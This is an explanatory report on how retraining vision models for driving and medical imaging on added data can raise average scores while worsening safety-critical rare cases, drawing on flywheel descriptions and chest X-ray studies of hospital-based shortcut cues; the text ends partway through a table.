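# When new training data makes a vision system worse at safety-critical cases

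## What changes when a deployed vision model is retrained on more data

A vision model is a neural network that takes images as input and returns labels or locations, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia or where a pedestrian is in a video frame. Carmakers, robotaxi companies and makers of medical software usually keep collecting and labeling images, adding them to the training set and training new versions of the model. The added images can raise the model's average score but make it worse at rare inputs where an error can injure someone, such as a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van. The scores that developers use to approve a release may not show this decline.

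### One turn of the cycle

*Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues, 2020) describes one such cycle at the chip company NVIDIA. The engineers started with a detector trained on 850,000 road images labelled with cars, pedestrians, bicycles, traffic signs and traffic lights. Few of those images showed people or bicycles at night, so the engineers took 2 million unlabelled night images from recordings, ran eight detectors over them, and ranked the images by how uncertain the detectors were. They sent the top 19,000 to human annotators. They then added nine-tenths of these to the old training set, kept one-tenth for testing, and trained new versions of the detector on the enlarged set.

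On the new night images, the detection score rose by 5.9% for bicycles and 3.3% for people. Some of those images were selected by the same method as the training data, which makes the gains look larger. On night images picked by human experts, the gains were 3.2% for bicycles and 1.4% for people. On the original test set of 33,000 images, the new versions scored about the same as the old one.

That experiment did not include a release. In a product, the developer then decides to replace the old version, and the cycle starts again. The robotaxi company Waymo describes the current form of this cycle in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Automated systems and riders' feedback flag weak driving, software labels the relevant recordings, and engineers retrain the models and validate them in simulation and then against a safety framework. The industry calls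 this loop a data flywheel. In *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) list its steps as incident triage, reproduction of the fault, data acquisition, labelling, training, evaluation and release review. They regard most of these steps as limited by human labour, even where training runs automatically.

Under the US FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer of an AI medical device can submit a plan that describes its intended modifications, how it will develop and validate them, and what their impact will be. The FDA reviews the plan once, and the manufacturer then needs no new submission for each modification in it.

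### What training minimises

Training adjusts the network's parameters to make one number small, the average loss over the training set. The loss measures how wrong the output is on a single example. In the notation of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the quantity is

(1/n) Σ l(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where n is the number of training examples, f(xᵢ) the model's output for image i, yᵢ the correct label and l the loss. Now sort the images into kinds, with n_g images of kind g and an average loss L_g on that kind. The same quantity becomes Σ (n_g/n) L_g. Each kind of case has a weight equal to its share of the training set, and how much harm an error could do has no place in the formula.

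Adding m images of one kind therefore lowers the weight of every other kind from n_g/n to n_g/(n + m), even though the images of those other kinds haven't changed. Suppose 850 of 850,000 images show half-hidden pedestrians, a share of 0.1%. Adding 850,000 images of clear motorway would cut that share to 0.05%. The NVIDIA addition was much smaller. Its roughly 17,000 new training images reduced the weight of each old one by 2%, while people and bicycles at night gained a great deal.

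A rare case's share of the training data doesn't fully determine how well a network handles it, because a large network can often fit every training example, leaving little loss to trade between kinds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* with Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water; only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. A standard network classified the training images perfectly in every group, but on test images its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. When the researchers added a strong penalty that kept the network from fitting every example, average training accuracy was still 97.6%, but accuracy in the worst group fell to 35.7%. New data can therefore hurt a rare case in two ways. If the network can't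 fit every example, it sacrifices the cases with the least weight in the training loss. Even if it can, it may learn a cue, such as the background, that fails on new examples of the rare case, which can't be predicted by counting images.

### The scores that developers compare

Accuracy is the share of test cases that the model gets right. For an object detector, two other ratios are more useful. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that correspond to real objects. Both depend on the confidence threshold, the minimum confidence at which a detection counts. Average precision combines them over a range of thresholds. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, write it as Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ, the sum of the precision P at each threshold weighted by the increase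 in recall R since the previous one. Mean average precision is the mean of average precision over classes such as car, pedestrian and bicycle. According to *EPSM* (2025), average precision and mean average precision remain the usual scores for object detection.

Each is an aggregate metric, one number for a whole test set, that doesn't account for how dangerous an error is. Ceccarelli and Montecchi give the example of two cars, one on a collision course and the other driving away. Average precision counts missing either car as the same error. They built an alternative that weights objects by distance, collision course and time to collision, and applied it to nine detectors on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. In several settings, the top detector in the standard ranking was no longer the preferable one.

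Measuring performance in more detail requires dividing the test set into slices, which are subsets of test cases that share a property, such as pedestrians at night. A safety-critical case is an input on which an error can lead to injury or death, however rare the input is. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among a fixed list of groups. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, used it for chest X-rays from pairs of hospitals, with patients at each hospital grouped by whether they had the disease, making four groups per pair. If a model fails on one of the four groups, worst-group accuracy will be low even when overall accuracy is high.

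### Kinds of distribution shift

Adding data usually changes the composition of the training set as well as its size, and this change in composition is one form of distribution shift. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines four kinds of shift, using x for the input, y for the label and p for a probability. The definitions apply unchanged to images.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
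|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Inputs, p(x) | Label for a given input, p(y given x) | More images in rain; a pedestrian is still a pedestrian |
| Label shift | Frequency of labels, p(y) | Appearance of each label, p(x given y) | More patients with a collapsed lung |
| Concept shift | Meaning of labels, p(y given x) | Inputs, p(x) | Annotators begin to mark scooter riders as cyclists |
| Subpopulation shift | Shares of subgroups | Cases within each subgroup | Motorway scenes go from a third of the set to two-thirds |

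Subpopulation shift matters most for rare cases. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) divides it further into four types. A class may be scarce in training, an attribute such as darkness may be scarce, an attribute may be missing from training altogether, or an attribute may be spuriously correlated with a label, so that the two occur together in training but not in use.

Real additions of data combine these kinds of change. In the data that Compton and colleagues used, edema (fluid in the lungs) appeared in 26.0% of the X-rays in one collection and 1.2% of those in another. Merging the two changes how the images look and how often the label appears, and it creates a correlation between hospital and disease that neither collection contained alone.

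The developer makes all of those changes, but a model can also lose accuracy without being retrained if the conditions in which it is used change. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* describes how a new detector, or a change to image processing or radiation dose, can alter the images that breast-screening software receives. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, adds changes in the patients and in the definition of a disease.

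Running the old and new versions on the same recent images helps to show whether errors come from retraining or from a change in the world. If the old version also fails on them, the world has probably changed. If only the new version fails, the retraining caused the errors, though perhaps through chance in the training run rather than the added data. The two causes often occur together, because a change in the world is a common reason for adding data.

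### A loss that the average does not show

A hypothetical test set has 100,000 images, of which 99,800 are routine and 200 are safety-critical. Each of the 200 shows a pedestrian the car must detect, so every error among them is a missed pedestrian. After the model is retrained on more data, its accuracy rises from 95% to 96% on the routine images but falls from 90% to 80% on the safety-critical ones.

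| | Images | Old version, correct | New version, correct | Errors, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 99,800 | 94,810 | 95,808 | 4,990 → 3,992 |
| Safety-critical | 200 | 180 | 160 | 20 → 40 |
| All | 100,000 | 94,990 (94.99%) | 95,968 (95.97%) | 5,010 → 4,032 |

Aggregate accuracy rises by almost a full point while critical misses double. The critical slice has almost no influence on the aggregate because it makes up 0.2% of the test set. A ten-point fall in accuracy on that slice lowers the aggregate by only 0.02 points, and twenty more correct answers on routine images would cancel it. If the new version had missed all 200 pedestrians, aggregate accuracy would still have risen, to 95.81%.

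The new version makes 998 fewer routine errors but 20 more critical ones, so it does more harm than good if one critical error is worse than about 50 routine errors. Failing to detect a pedestrian is easily that much worse than misplacing a box around a parked car.

In this example a developer who looked at the slice would see the loss at once. It becomes a silent regression when nobody checks the slice, or when the test set has little or no data for it. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, tagged 1,000 frames from a public driving dataset by the risks they contained. Only two (0.2%) were night scenes. A procedure designed to favour risky frames picked 200 for closer study, and these still included only those two at night. NVIDIA's original test set had a similar gap. It did not show an improvement of several percent on cyclists at night, and there is no reason to think it would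 have shown a loss of the same size.

Averaging results by class reveals some failures but can hide others. It gives rare and common classes the same weight in the overall figure, as *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) points out, so a collapse on bicycles would show. But good results on other pedestrians can hide a collapse on pedestrians at night. In medicine, the relevant subset may not have a name. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets that the labels did not distinguish.

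Test data can also have the same flaw as the added training data. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a company that trained a roadside detector with extra images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture. This is an anecdote without figures, but the mechanism is clear.

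Some developers guard against this by deciding part of the test in advance, which works only for the skills they think to include. *WeVisOne-VL* (2026) describes a general vision model whose errors are fed back into new versions of the training data, while one monitoring set is reserved for detecting regressions and never used for training. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an experiment that taught driving models to handle stop signs while measuring how often they still avoided half-hidden pedestrians, a skill from an earlier round.

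### Four views of the problem

Developers and researchers disagree about where such losses come from and what to do about them. Their positions fall into four views:

- More data, if developers choose it well, cures rare failures; Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, for instance, describe the flywheel as a loop that progressively improves both model and dataset.
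- The mix of data decides, and a badly matched source can do damage, as when Compton and colleagues added a second hospital's X-rays and worst-group accuracy fell in 43% of settings.
- Every retraining moves errors around, so that some cases the old version got right come out wrong in the new one (negative flips), and Chang and colleagues accordingly count more frequent retraining as more opportunities for regressions.
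- Release checks must catch what training cannot prevent, which is why *PRIME 2.0* asks developers to repeat every pre-deployment test after a change and Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) applies the analysis behind the first launch to safety-relevant software updates as well.

A company can hold more than one of these views. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes the flywheel as the source of improvement, but a new version goes on the road only after the safety framework has confirmed the absence of unreasonable risk.

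The disagreement is about four factual questions. The first is whether a loss on rare cases comes from the particular images a developer added, so that better selection would avoid it, or from retraining itself. The second is whether larger models and better data mixtures eliminate these losses or only make them rarer. The third is whether a test with 200 critical images, or with two, can distinguish a real loss from chance and trace it to the added data. The fourth is whether deployed cars and medical devices get worse at dangerous cases after an update, or whether the record shows them improving from one version to the next.

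## The view that more, better chosen data cures rare failures

On this view, a rare failure comes from a gap in the training data. If a detector misses pedestrians behind parked vans, its training set held too few images of them, and the remedy is to find more, label them and retrain. Most people who hold this view build driving systems at companies that can search images from large fleets of cars. Much of their engineering goes into choosing which images to add.

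### Tesla's data engine

Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, called the company's version of the data flywheel the "data engine." In a 2019 talk, he summarized it as "you spin this data engine loop over and over" (quoted in Morris, *Tesla's Andrej Karpathy Talks Neural Networks & Tesla Autopilot*).

In February 2020 Karpathy showed how Tesla had applied it to a rare case, stop signs partly covered by leaves. According to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, engineers could tell that the network had trouble with these signs partly from the way the boxes it drew around them flickered. They used images they already had to train a separate detector for hidden stop signs, then sent it to customers' cars to collect similar images. The cars sent back tens of thousands of new examples, which the engineers used to improve the main system.

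The separate detector could save annotators work even if most of its picks were wrong. Suppose one road image in 100,000 shows a hidden stop sign, and one in ten of the detector's picks does. Annotators would then check an average of ten images to find each sign, instead of 100,000 images. The article says that accuracy improved but gives no figure.

By June 2021 the loop had six steps, which Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* lists from a conference talk:

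1. Tesla installs the new network in customers' cars in "shadow mode", where it processes live camera images but has no control over the car.
2. Engineers observe its predictions. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021) reports that they compared these with the old network's output, the radar and the driver's behaviour.
3. They adjust the triggers, hand-written rules for picking out scenes that may be worth training on. Tesla had 221 of them. Some looked for disagreement between two cameras or between camera and radar, others for situations such as tunnel exits or cars with objects on top.
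4. They turn wrong predictions into unit tests, small fixed checks to run on later versions.
5. They add similar examples to the training set. Very large networks, too slow to run in a car, do most of the labelling, and people correct the result.
6. They retrain, and the loop starts again.

Tesla went through this loop seven times for that release. The final 1.5-petabyte dataset had one million ten-second clips (about 2,800 hours of driving) and six billion labelled objects (6,000 per clip). NVIDIA's *Tesla Unveils Top AV Training Supercomputer Powered by NVIDIA A100 GPUs* gives a rate of 36 frames per second, so the object count presumably includes the same car many times.

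The data engine can collect only failures that produce a detectable signal. If the camera network and the radar both miss a pedestrian, and the driver has no reason to brake, triggers that rely on disagreement won't fire. Situation triggers help here, but only in situations an engineer has thought of.

### The loops of 2025 and 2026

Tesla has since switched to a single network that turns camera images directly into steering and acceleration (Elluswamy, 2025, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*). Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, still describes much the same way of collecting data. Besides explicit triggers, Tesla uses small networks that look for specific scenarios, and it compares what the model predicted with what then happened. It uses the same search to build a balanced test set, because a random sample from the fleet would be mostly uneventful motorway driving. Tesla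 also replays old failures in a learned simulator. In one example, an earlier network had passed too close to a pedestrian, and a newer one moved over as soon as the pedestrian came out from behind a car.

In its loop, Waymo generates better behaviour for events flagged as poor driving and uses that as training data. Waymo also says it is impossible to find every edge case on the road. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) presents a generator that produces camera and lidar data for events such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant.

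Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, puts the most emphasis on choosing the right data. Its *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) calls more data "necessary, but not sufficient" and describes two in-house tools, Meteor for finding failures and Genario for generating variations of them. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives an example involving partly hidden pedestrians. Meteor analyzes the detector's errors and describes a possible cause, in this case that the detector relies on seeing a head, torso and legs together. It then searches an index of recordings with phrases such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood". If the detector does significantly worse on the retrieved images than on average, Meteor accepts the explanation and passes those images on for training. When there isn't enough real footage, Genario makes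 synthetic versions at night, in rain or in snow.

In the stop sign case, engineers had to recognise and name the failure themselves. Meteor automates that step and discards errors that don't recur in similar scenes. The two Mobileye articles describe the method but don't report how much the detector improved on hidden pedestrians afterwards, so they don't show that it fixes the failure.

### Evidence that accuracy grows with data

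The broader case for data rests on scaling studies, which train the same kind of network on larger and larger datasets. In an influential early study of images, *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) pretrained networks on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million web images, then trained them further on standard detection tasks. Accuracy grew with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase added roughly the same number of points, and larger networks gained more. On COCO, a common detection benchmark, average precision rose from 34.3 with pretraining on ImageNet's 1.2 million images to 37.4 when the 300 million web images were added.

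Their results by class support the view more strongly than the average does. On a second benchmark with 20 classes, the network pretrained on the 300 million images beat the one pretrained on ImageNet in every class. It scored 86.4 for people and 88.8 for bicycles, compared with 79.5 and 80.6 for the ImageNet network. The researchers had not selected the images to help with any of these classes.

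A third network, pretrained on ImageNet and then on the 300 million images, had almost the same average as the one pretrained only on the 300 million (81.3 against 81.4), but it scored 6.0 points lower on sheep and 5.4 higher on chairs. Some of this difference may be due to chance in the training runs, but scores for individual classes can still change by several points when the average barely changes.

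In *STELLAR* (2026), Li, Huang and colleagues trained driving detectors at Waymo on up to 50 million examples from 169,000 hours of driving, about 60 times the length of Tesla's 2021 clips. The detectors used camera, lidar and radar data and had up to about 500 million parameters. More data lowered the loss at every model size, but by less and less. Li and colleagues attribute the slowdown to errors in the automatic labels and to repetition, since much driving looks alike even in separate recordings. Repetition is a reason to select images rather than just collect more. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios worked better than adding randomly sampled ones.

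A related Waymo study, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), examined the car's behaviour instead of its vision. It used 447,000 hours of driving to train models that predict where road users will go and plan the car's path. As computing power, model size and dataset size increased together, prediction improved for pedestrians and cyclists as well as for cars. The models also failed fewer simulated scenarios in a test set chosen for interest and diversity, which is closer to rare events than an average over ordinary driving. But a scenario counted as failed if the car collided or if it made much more or much less progress than a human driver, so the improvement could come partly from less timid driving.

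None of these experiments isolates a safety-critical case. They make it likely that adding a large, varied set of training data will improve performance on most kinds of input, but they don't show that it will improve, or even maintain, performance on a particular rare kind.

### Adding data for the worst-served group

A more direct test comes from face recognition. Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern (2023), in *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition*, imitated a company that learns from an audit that its system works badly for one racial group and collects more photographs of that group. The task was to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They used three public datasets, each divided into four groups:

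| Dataset | Training people per group | Images per person | Training images per group | Test people per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 180 | 25 | 4,500 | 20 |
| VMER | 400 | 108 | 43,200 | 24 |
| BUPT | 5,000 | 18 | 90,000 | 3,000 |

They started with a training set of people from a single group, added people in batches from the same group or another, and trained a new model from scratch on each enlarged set. They used three standard face recognition models, SE-ResNet, CenterLoss and SphereFace. They scored each model by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it rates two photographs of the same person as more similar than two photographs of different people.

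In all three datasets and with all three models, the group with the lowest initial AUC gained significantly more from its own data than from any other group's. Every addition raised the AUC of every group, even when the added group had been missing from the training set. Hong and colleagues relate this to the capacity of large networks to fit new kinds of example while still fitting old ones.

Two of their findings complicate the idea that the best way to improve poor results on a group is to add more data from that group. In BUPT, adding images from the African and Caucasian groups improved results on Asian and Indian faces more than adding Asian and Indian images did. The researchers could not establish why. Adding data from the best-served group improved results for every group but widened the gap between them.

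This is good evidence that adding data *can* leave other groups unharmed. It applies less well to a hospital or a car, because all the images in each experiment came from one dataset, whereas Compton and colleagues, who found frequent losses in the worst group, combined X-rays from different hospitals. A racial group with thousands of images is also far from rare, and a rise in its average performance could hide worse results on its badly lit faces, for example.

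### Why gains slow in the tail

People who hold this view concede that progress slows in the long tail, the many kinds of case that each occur only a few times. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) offer a mathematical reason in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*. Both are executives of Mobileye, which competes with companies that rely more heavily on scale, and their article ends by directing readers to Meteor. Mobileye therefore has a stake in the conclusion. Their argument uses a synthetic model and includes no measurements from a driving system.

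In the model, a small network trains on one example at a time. Nine times in ten, the example is of a common type with two correct answers, and its label is one of the two, picked at random. Otherwise, the example is one of many rare ones, each with a single correct answer. The r-th most frequent rare example appears with probability proportional to r^−β, so a smaller β means a heavier tail.

Take a rare example with probability p. In T training steps it appears about pT times, and each appearance pushes the relevant part of the network in the right direction. Common examples push that part at random, because their labels are random. These pushes largely cancel, and their sum grows only as √(T/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

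pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td)

The network learns the rare example reliably once this ratio reaches some constant, which takes on the order of 1/(dp²) steps. A case ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times as many steps. Since it appears at a tenth of the rate, the network must train on it ten times as many times in total.

The amount of data needed to reduce the overall error then depends on the tail. With β = 2, it grows as the fourth power of the improvement, so a hundredfold cut in error takes 10⁸ times as much data. With β = 1.25, it grows as the tenth power, and the same cut takes 10²⁰ times as much. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua emphasise the larger number because it matches the slow rate of improvement they cite for language models. They don't estimate β for driving data, and the result is extremely sensitive to it.

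Their noise also comes entirely from the random labels. This fits planning, where a driver could properly pass an obstacle on either side but the recording shows only one choice. It fits detection less well, since a pedestrian is either in the image or not, although careless labelling could have a similar effect.

If the model is roughly right, choosing data pays off handsomely. Raising a case's share of the training data tenfold reduces the training needed to learn it a hundredfold. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accordingly propose to replace the usual average loss with

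min_θ max_s E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from G(s)

Here θ is the network's parameters, s is a scenario that Meteor can describe in words, such as a motorcyclist lying in the road, and G(s) is a source of varied examples of that scenario. Training concentrates on the scenario with the highest average loss, however rare it is. Averaging within the scenario keeps one mislabelled image from dominating. This protects only against failures in scenarios that the software has found and named.

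### What should happen when the addition is aimed elsewhere

Many additions to the training data have nothing to do with the rare case that later matters. For example, a company may retrain on images from a new city when its main worry is half-hidden pedestrians everywhere. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, says that if developers add all the data up front and give the model enough capacity, it can improve on everything at once, without a "whack-a-mole problem" in which fixing one thing breaks another. He adds that Tesla still needs good evaluation to catch such breakages before release.

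If this view is right, a network with enough capacity, retrained on correctly labeled old and new data together, should do as well as before on the rare case or slightly better. Any drop in performance should be no larger than the chance variation between training runs. If a larger drop does appear, adding examples of that case should remove it without causing a drop elsewhere.

Under Mobileye's formula, however, untargeted data can do harm, at least when the labels of the common images are noisy. Suppose a developer doubles a training set using only common images. The rare case's share p halves and one pass through the data takes twice as many steps, so the ratio p√(Td) falls by 29%. To restore the old ratio, the developer would have to train for four times as many steps as before or add examples of the rare case.

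A loss of that sort is consistent with the view, because longer training or better selection would repair it. The view would be harder to defend if large, fully trained networks repeatedly got worse at rare cases after correctly labelled data was added, and if adding more examples of those cases either didn't help or moved the errors to other rare cases.

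## How an added source can teach a model the wrong cue

Researchers who merge X-ray collections from different hospitals have produced the most direct evidence that the mix of data can matter more than its amount. They explain that a disease is more common in one hospital's images than in another's, and that the images carry traces of the hospital they came from. A network that picks up those traces can lower its average loss by using the hospital as a clue to the disease.

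### How the hospital becomes a clue

Compton and colleagues used four public collections of chest X-rays (MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest), each from a different hospital. Diseases are far more common in some collections than in others. The table's last column compares the odds of disease (sick images per healthy image) in the two collections that differ most.

| Label | Highest share | Lowest share | Ratio of odds |
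|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 6.82% (MIMIC) | 1.31% (NIH) | 5.5 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 17.05% (MIMIC) | 2.51% (NIH) | 8.0 |
| Edema | 26.01% (CheXpert) | 1.23% (PadChest) | 28 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 9.25% (CheXpert) | 0.31% (PadChest) | 33 |

For pneumonia, the odds are 1 to 13.7 in MIMIC and 1 to 75 in NIH. These are prior odds, the odds before anyone has looked at the lungs. Bayes' rule combines them with the visual evidence:

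odds of disease given the image = prior odds at that hospital × P(image | disease) / P(image | no disease)

The fraction on the right measures how strongly the image favours disease. Before pneumonia becomes more likely than not, the evidence must favour it by more than 13.7 to 1 in a MIMIC image and by more than 75 to 1 in an NIH image. A sick patient at NIH therefore needs 5.5 times as much visual evidence as one in MIMIC. (This assumes that pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals, although their scanners and labelling habits differ.)

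The network can learn this rule without an engineer programming it, because training on the average loss pushes its output towards the true probability of disease given everything in the image, including traces of the hospital it came from.

A network can easily learn to tell which hospital an X-ray came from. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained to do this from the image alone, which was right on 99.95% of images from NIH and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left or right, but most other regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the source.

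When Compton and colleagues cropped X-rays to the central 8 × 8 pixels, a network could tell MIMIC and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images 99.6% of the time. It identified the exact hospital 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports near-perfect recognition of the same four collections from pixels alone. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) found dataset bias in large open X-ray collections with a range of models.

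Networks trained only to detect a disease also learn features that reveal which hospital an image came from. Compton and colleagues fitted a simple linear classifier to the internal features of such networks. It separated the hospitals almost perfectly, even hospitals that were not in the network's training data. The same features gave only 70–80% accuracy on the disease. The network could therefore use the hospital as a cue for diagnosis, though this result doesn't prove that it does.

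### A better average and more missed patients

Using the hospital as a cue can improve a network's average performance and still harm one group. Suppose, for example, that a network summarizes the visual evidence for pneumonia in a score s. Healthy patients' scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and sick patients' scores follow the same curve shifted up by 2. The evidence ratio is then e^(2s − 2).

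A network trained on MIMIC alone has learned MIMIC's prior odds and applies them to everyone, so it reports pneumonia when s exceeds 2.31. A network trained on both collections keeps that threshold for MIMIC images but raises it to 3.16 for images that look like NIH's. Among 100,000 NIH X-rays, 1,310 of which show pneumonia, the results would be:

| | Trained on MIMIC | Trained on MIMIC and NIH |
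|---|---|---|
| Sick patients found | 497 | 161 |
| Sick patients missed | 813 | 1,149 |
| False alarms | 1,038 | 78 |
| All errors | 1,851 | 1,227 |

Accuracy at NIH rises from 98.1% to 98.8%, and nothing changes for MIMIC patients, so overall accuracy rises too. The network makes a third fewer errors, but it finds only 161 of the sick NIH patients instead of 497. It raises 960 fewer false alarms and misses 336 more sick patients, which makes it worse overall if one missed pneumonia does more harm than about three false alarms.

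In this example the network detects signs of disease in the lungs as well as before, and the developer could undo the harm by lowering the threshold for NIH images. But if the hospital already explains much of the difference between sick and healthy images, training may do less to improve the network's detection of subtle signs in the lungs. This is worse, because no choice of threshold would repair it. To tell the two kinds of harm apart, researchers have to check whether the network still ranks sick patients above healthy ones *within* a single hospital.

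### What happened when a second hospital joined

Compton and colleagues set up their experiment in a way that favoured adding data. They trained one network on images from a base hospital and another on images from both that hospital and a second one, then tested each network on new images from both hospitals. The added data therefore came from the hospital missing from the first network's training. Twelve ordered pairs of hospitals and nine labels (seven diseases, "any of these" and "no finding") gave 108 settings, each with three training runs. The network was DenseNet-121, a standard image classifier with about 7 million parameters.

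Adding a source lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 settings (43%). When the combined training set was cut to the size of the original one, the share rose to 51%, so some of the benefit in the other settings had come simply from having more images.

To find out whether the hospital was to blame, they looked at which groups gained and which lost. A network that judged pneumonia by hospital alone, labeling every MIMIC patient sick and every NIH patient healthy, would be right about sick MIMIC patients and healthy NIH patients but wrong about healthy MIMIC patients and sick NIH patients. A network that relies on the hospital should therefore improve on the first two groups and get worse on the other two. That happened in 37 of the 47 settings with a loss. This is good evidence that those networks used the hospital, though a change of threshold, as in the example above, would produce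 the same pattern.

The size of the gap in prevalence also mattered. For most diseases, worst-group accuracy fell more when the disease was rarer in the added collection than in the original one. Adding NIH, where most of the diseases are uncommon, lowered worst-group accuracy in 59% of cases, compared with 33% for MIMIC.

But prevalence doesn't fully explain when added data hurts. The prevalence gap is wider for cardiomegaly than for pneumonia, yet adding data almost always helped with cardiomegaly and often hurt with pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so the network relies less on the hospital as a clue. They also mention that the hospitals may have labelled the diseases differently.

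The networks performed too poorly for any hospital to use them as they stand. Median worst-group accuracy was 0.36 for cardiomegaly and 0.16 for pneumonia, so in a typical pneumonia setting the network misclassified about five in six patients in its worst group. The default threshold is probably a large part of the reason. A network that reports a disease only when it is more likely than not will miss most cases of a rare disease, and the hypothetical network above found just 12% of sick NIH patients despite its good score. A developer would normally lower the threshold until the network found enough of the sick patients. Worst-group accuracy at one threshold doesn't measure how much of the loss would remain after that change.

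Compton and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They trained on one label at a time and never combined data from more than two hospitals. A larger network might have made better use of the extra images. They also decided when to stop training using a score that ignores which hospital each image came from, although a developer who knew the sources could have tracked performance on the worst group instead. The experiment shows that adding a hospital's data without further precautions often harms a group of patients, but not that the data itself is harmful.

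### Removing the correlation by balancing

One precaution is to make the disease equally common in both sources. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding images, mostly of healthy patients, from the hospital with the lower prevalence. For pneumonia in MIMIC and NIH, this would mean keeping all of the roughly 1,480 NIH images of sick patients but only about 20,000 of the 111,500 images of healthy ones.

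The results depended on whether the original addition had done harm:

- In the 47 settings where adding the second hospital had lowered worst-group accuracy, balancing improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45. In only 33 of those did it also beat training on one hospital alone.
- In the 61 settings where the addition had not done harm, balancing made the result worse in 26.

In 14 of the 47 harmful cases (30%), a developer would have done better to leave out the second hospital. Discarding images probably caused the damage in the 26 cases. When the researchers compared balanced and unbalanced training sets of the same size, balancing hurt in 16% of settings instead of 27%.

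Balancing can also fail because it removes only the overall link between hospital and disease, and a link can remain among images that look alike. Suppose a grey haze can come either from fluid in the lungs or from the second hospital's image processing. Even if both hospitals have the same share of sick patients, the right reading of a hazy image depends on where it was taken. A network that can't identify the hospital with certainty may then misread some of these images. Compton and colleagues found balancing least reliable for atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung. The hospital was also harder to identify from the features of networks trained on that label (93% accuracy, compared with 99% for the others).

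They tried only discarding data. Giving the rarer images more weight would keep all the data, but other studies they cite found that, with careful tuning, this worked no better than discarding.

### Why pooled results can look better than they are

Zech and colleagues found that training networks on X-rays from two hospitals, NIH and Mount Sinai, improved their average performance at detecting pneumonia. On a joint test set from both hospitals, the network trained on both reached an AUC of 0.931, while those trained on one hospital reached 0.773 (NIH) and 0.862 (Mount Sinai). AUC here is the probability that the network gives a patient with pneumonia a higher score than a patient without it.

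Within each hospital, the improvement disappeared:

| Test images | Trained on that hospital alone | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.733 |

Both differences are small enough to be chance. The joint score was high because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's. Of all possible pairs of one sick and one healthy patient across the two collections, about 73% combine a sick patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from NIH. A network ranks all of those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues confirmed this with a model that ignored the X-rays, ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia prevalence, and scored 0.861.

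The two studies therefore agree more than their main findings suggest. Zech and colleagues measured average performance, which improves when a network can identify the hospital, while Compton and colleagues measured performance in the groups for which using that cue causes more errors. The flat results within each hospital also suggest that in this case the network's reading of the lungs hardly changed, so much of the harm would have come from where the decision thresholds were set.

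Zech and colleagues then varied the correlation deliberately. They built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall share of pneumonia cases at 5%, changing only how those cases were divided between the hospitals. They tested each model on new images from the same two hospitals and from a third, Indiana University's hospital network.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
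|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
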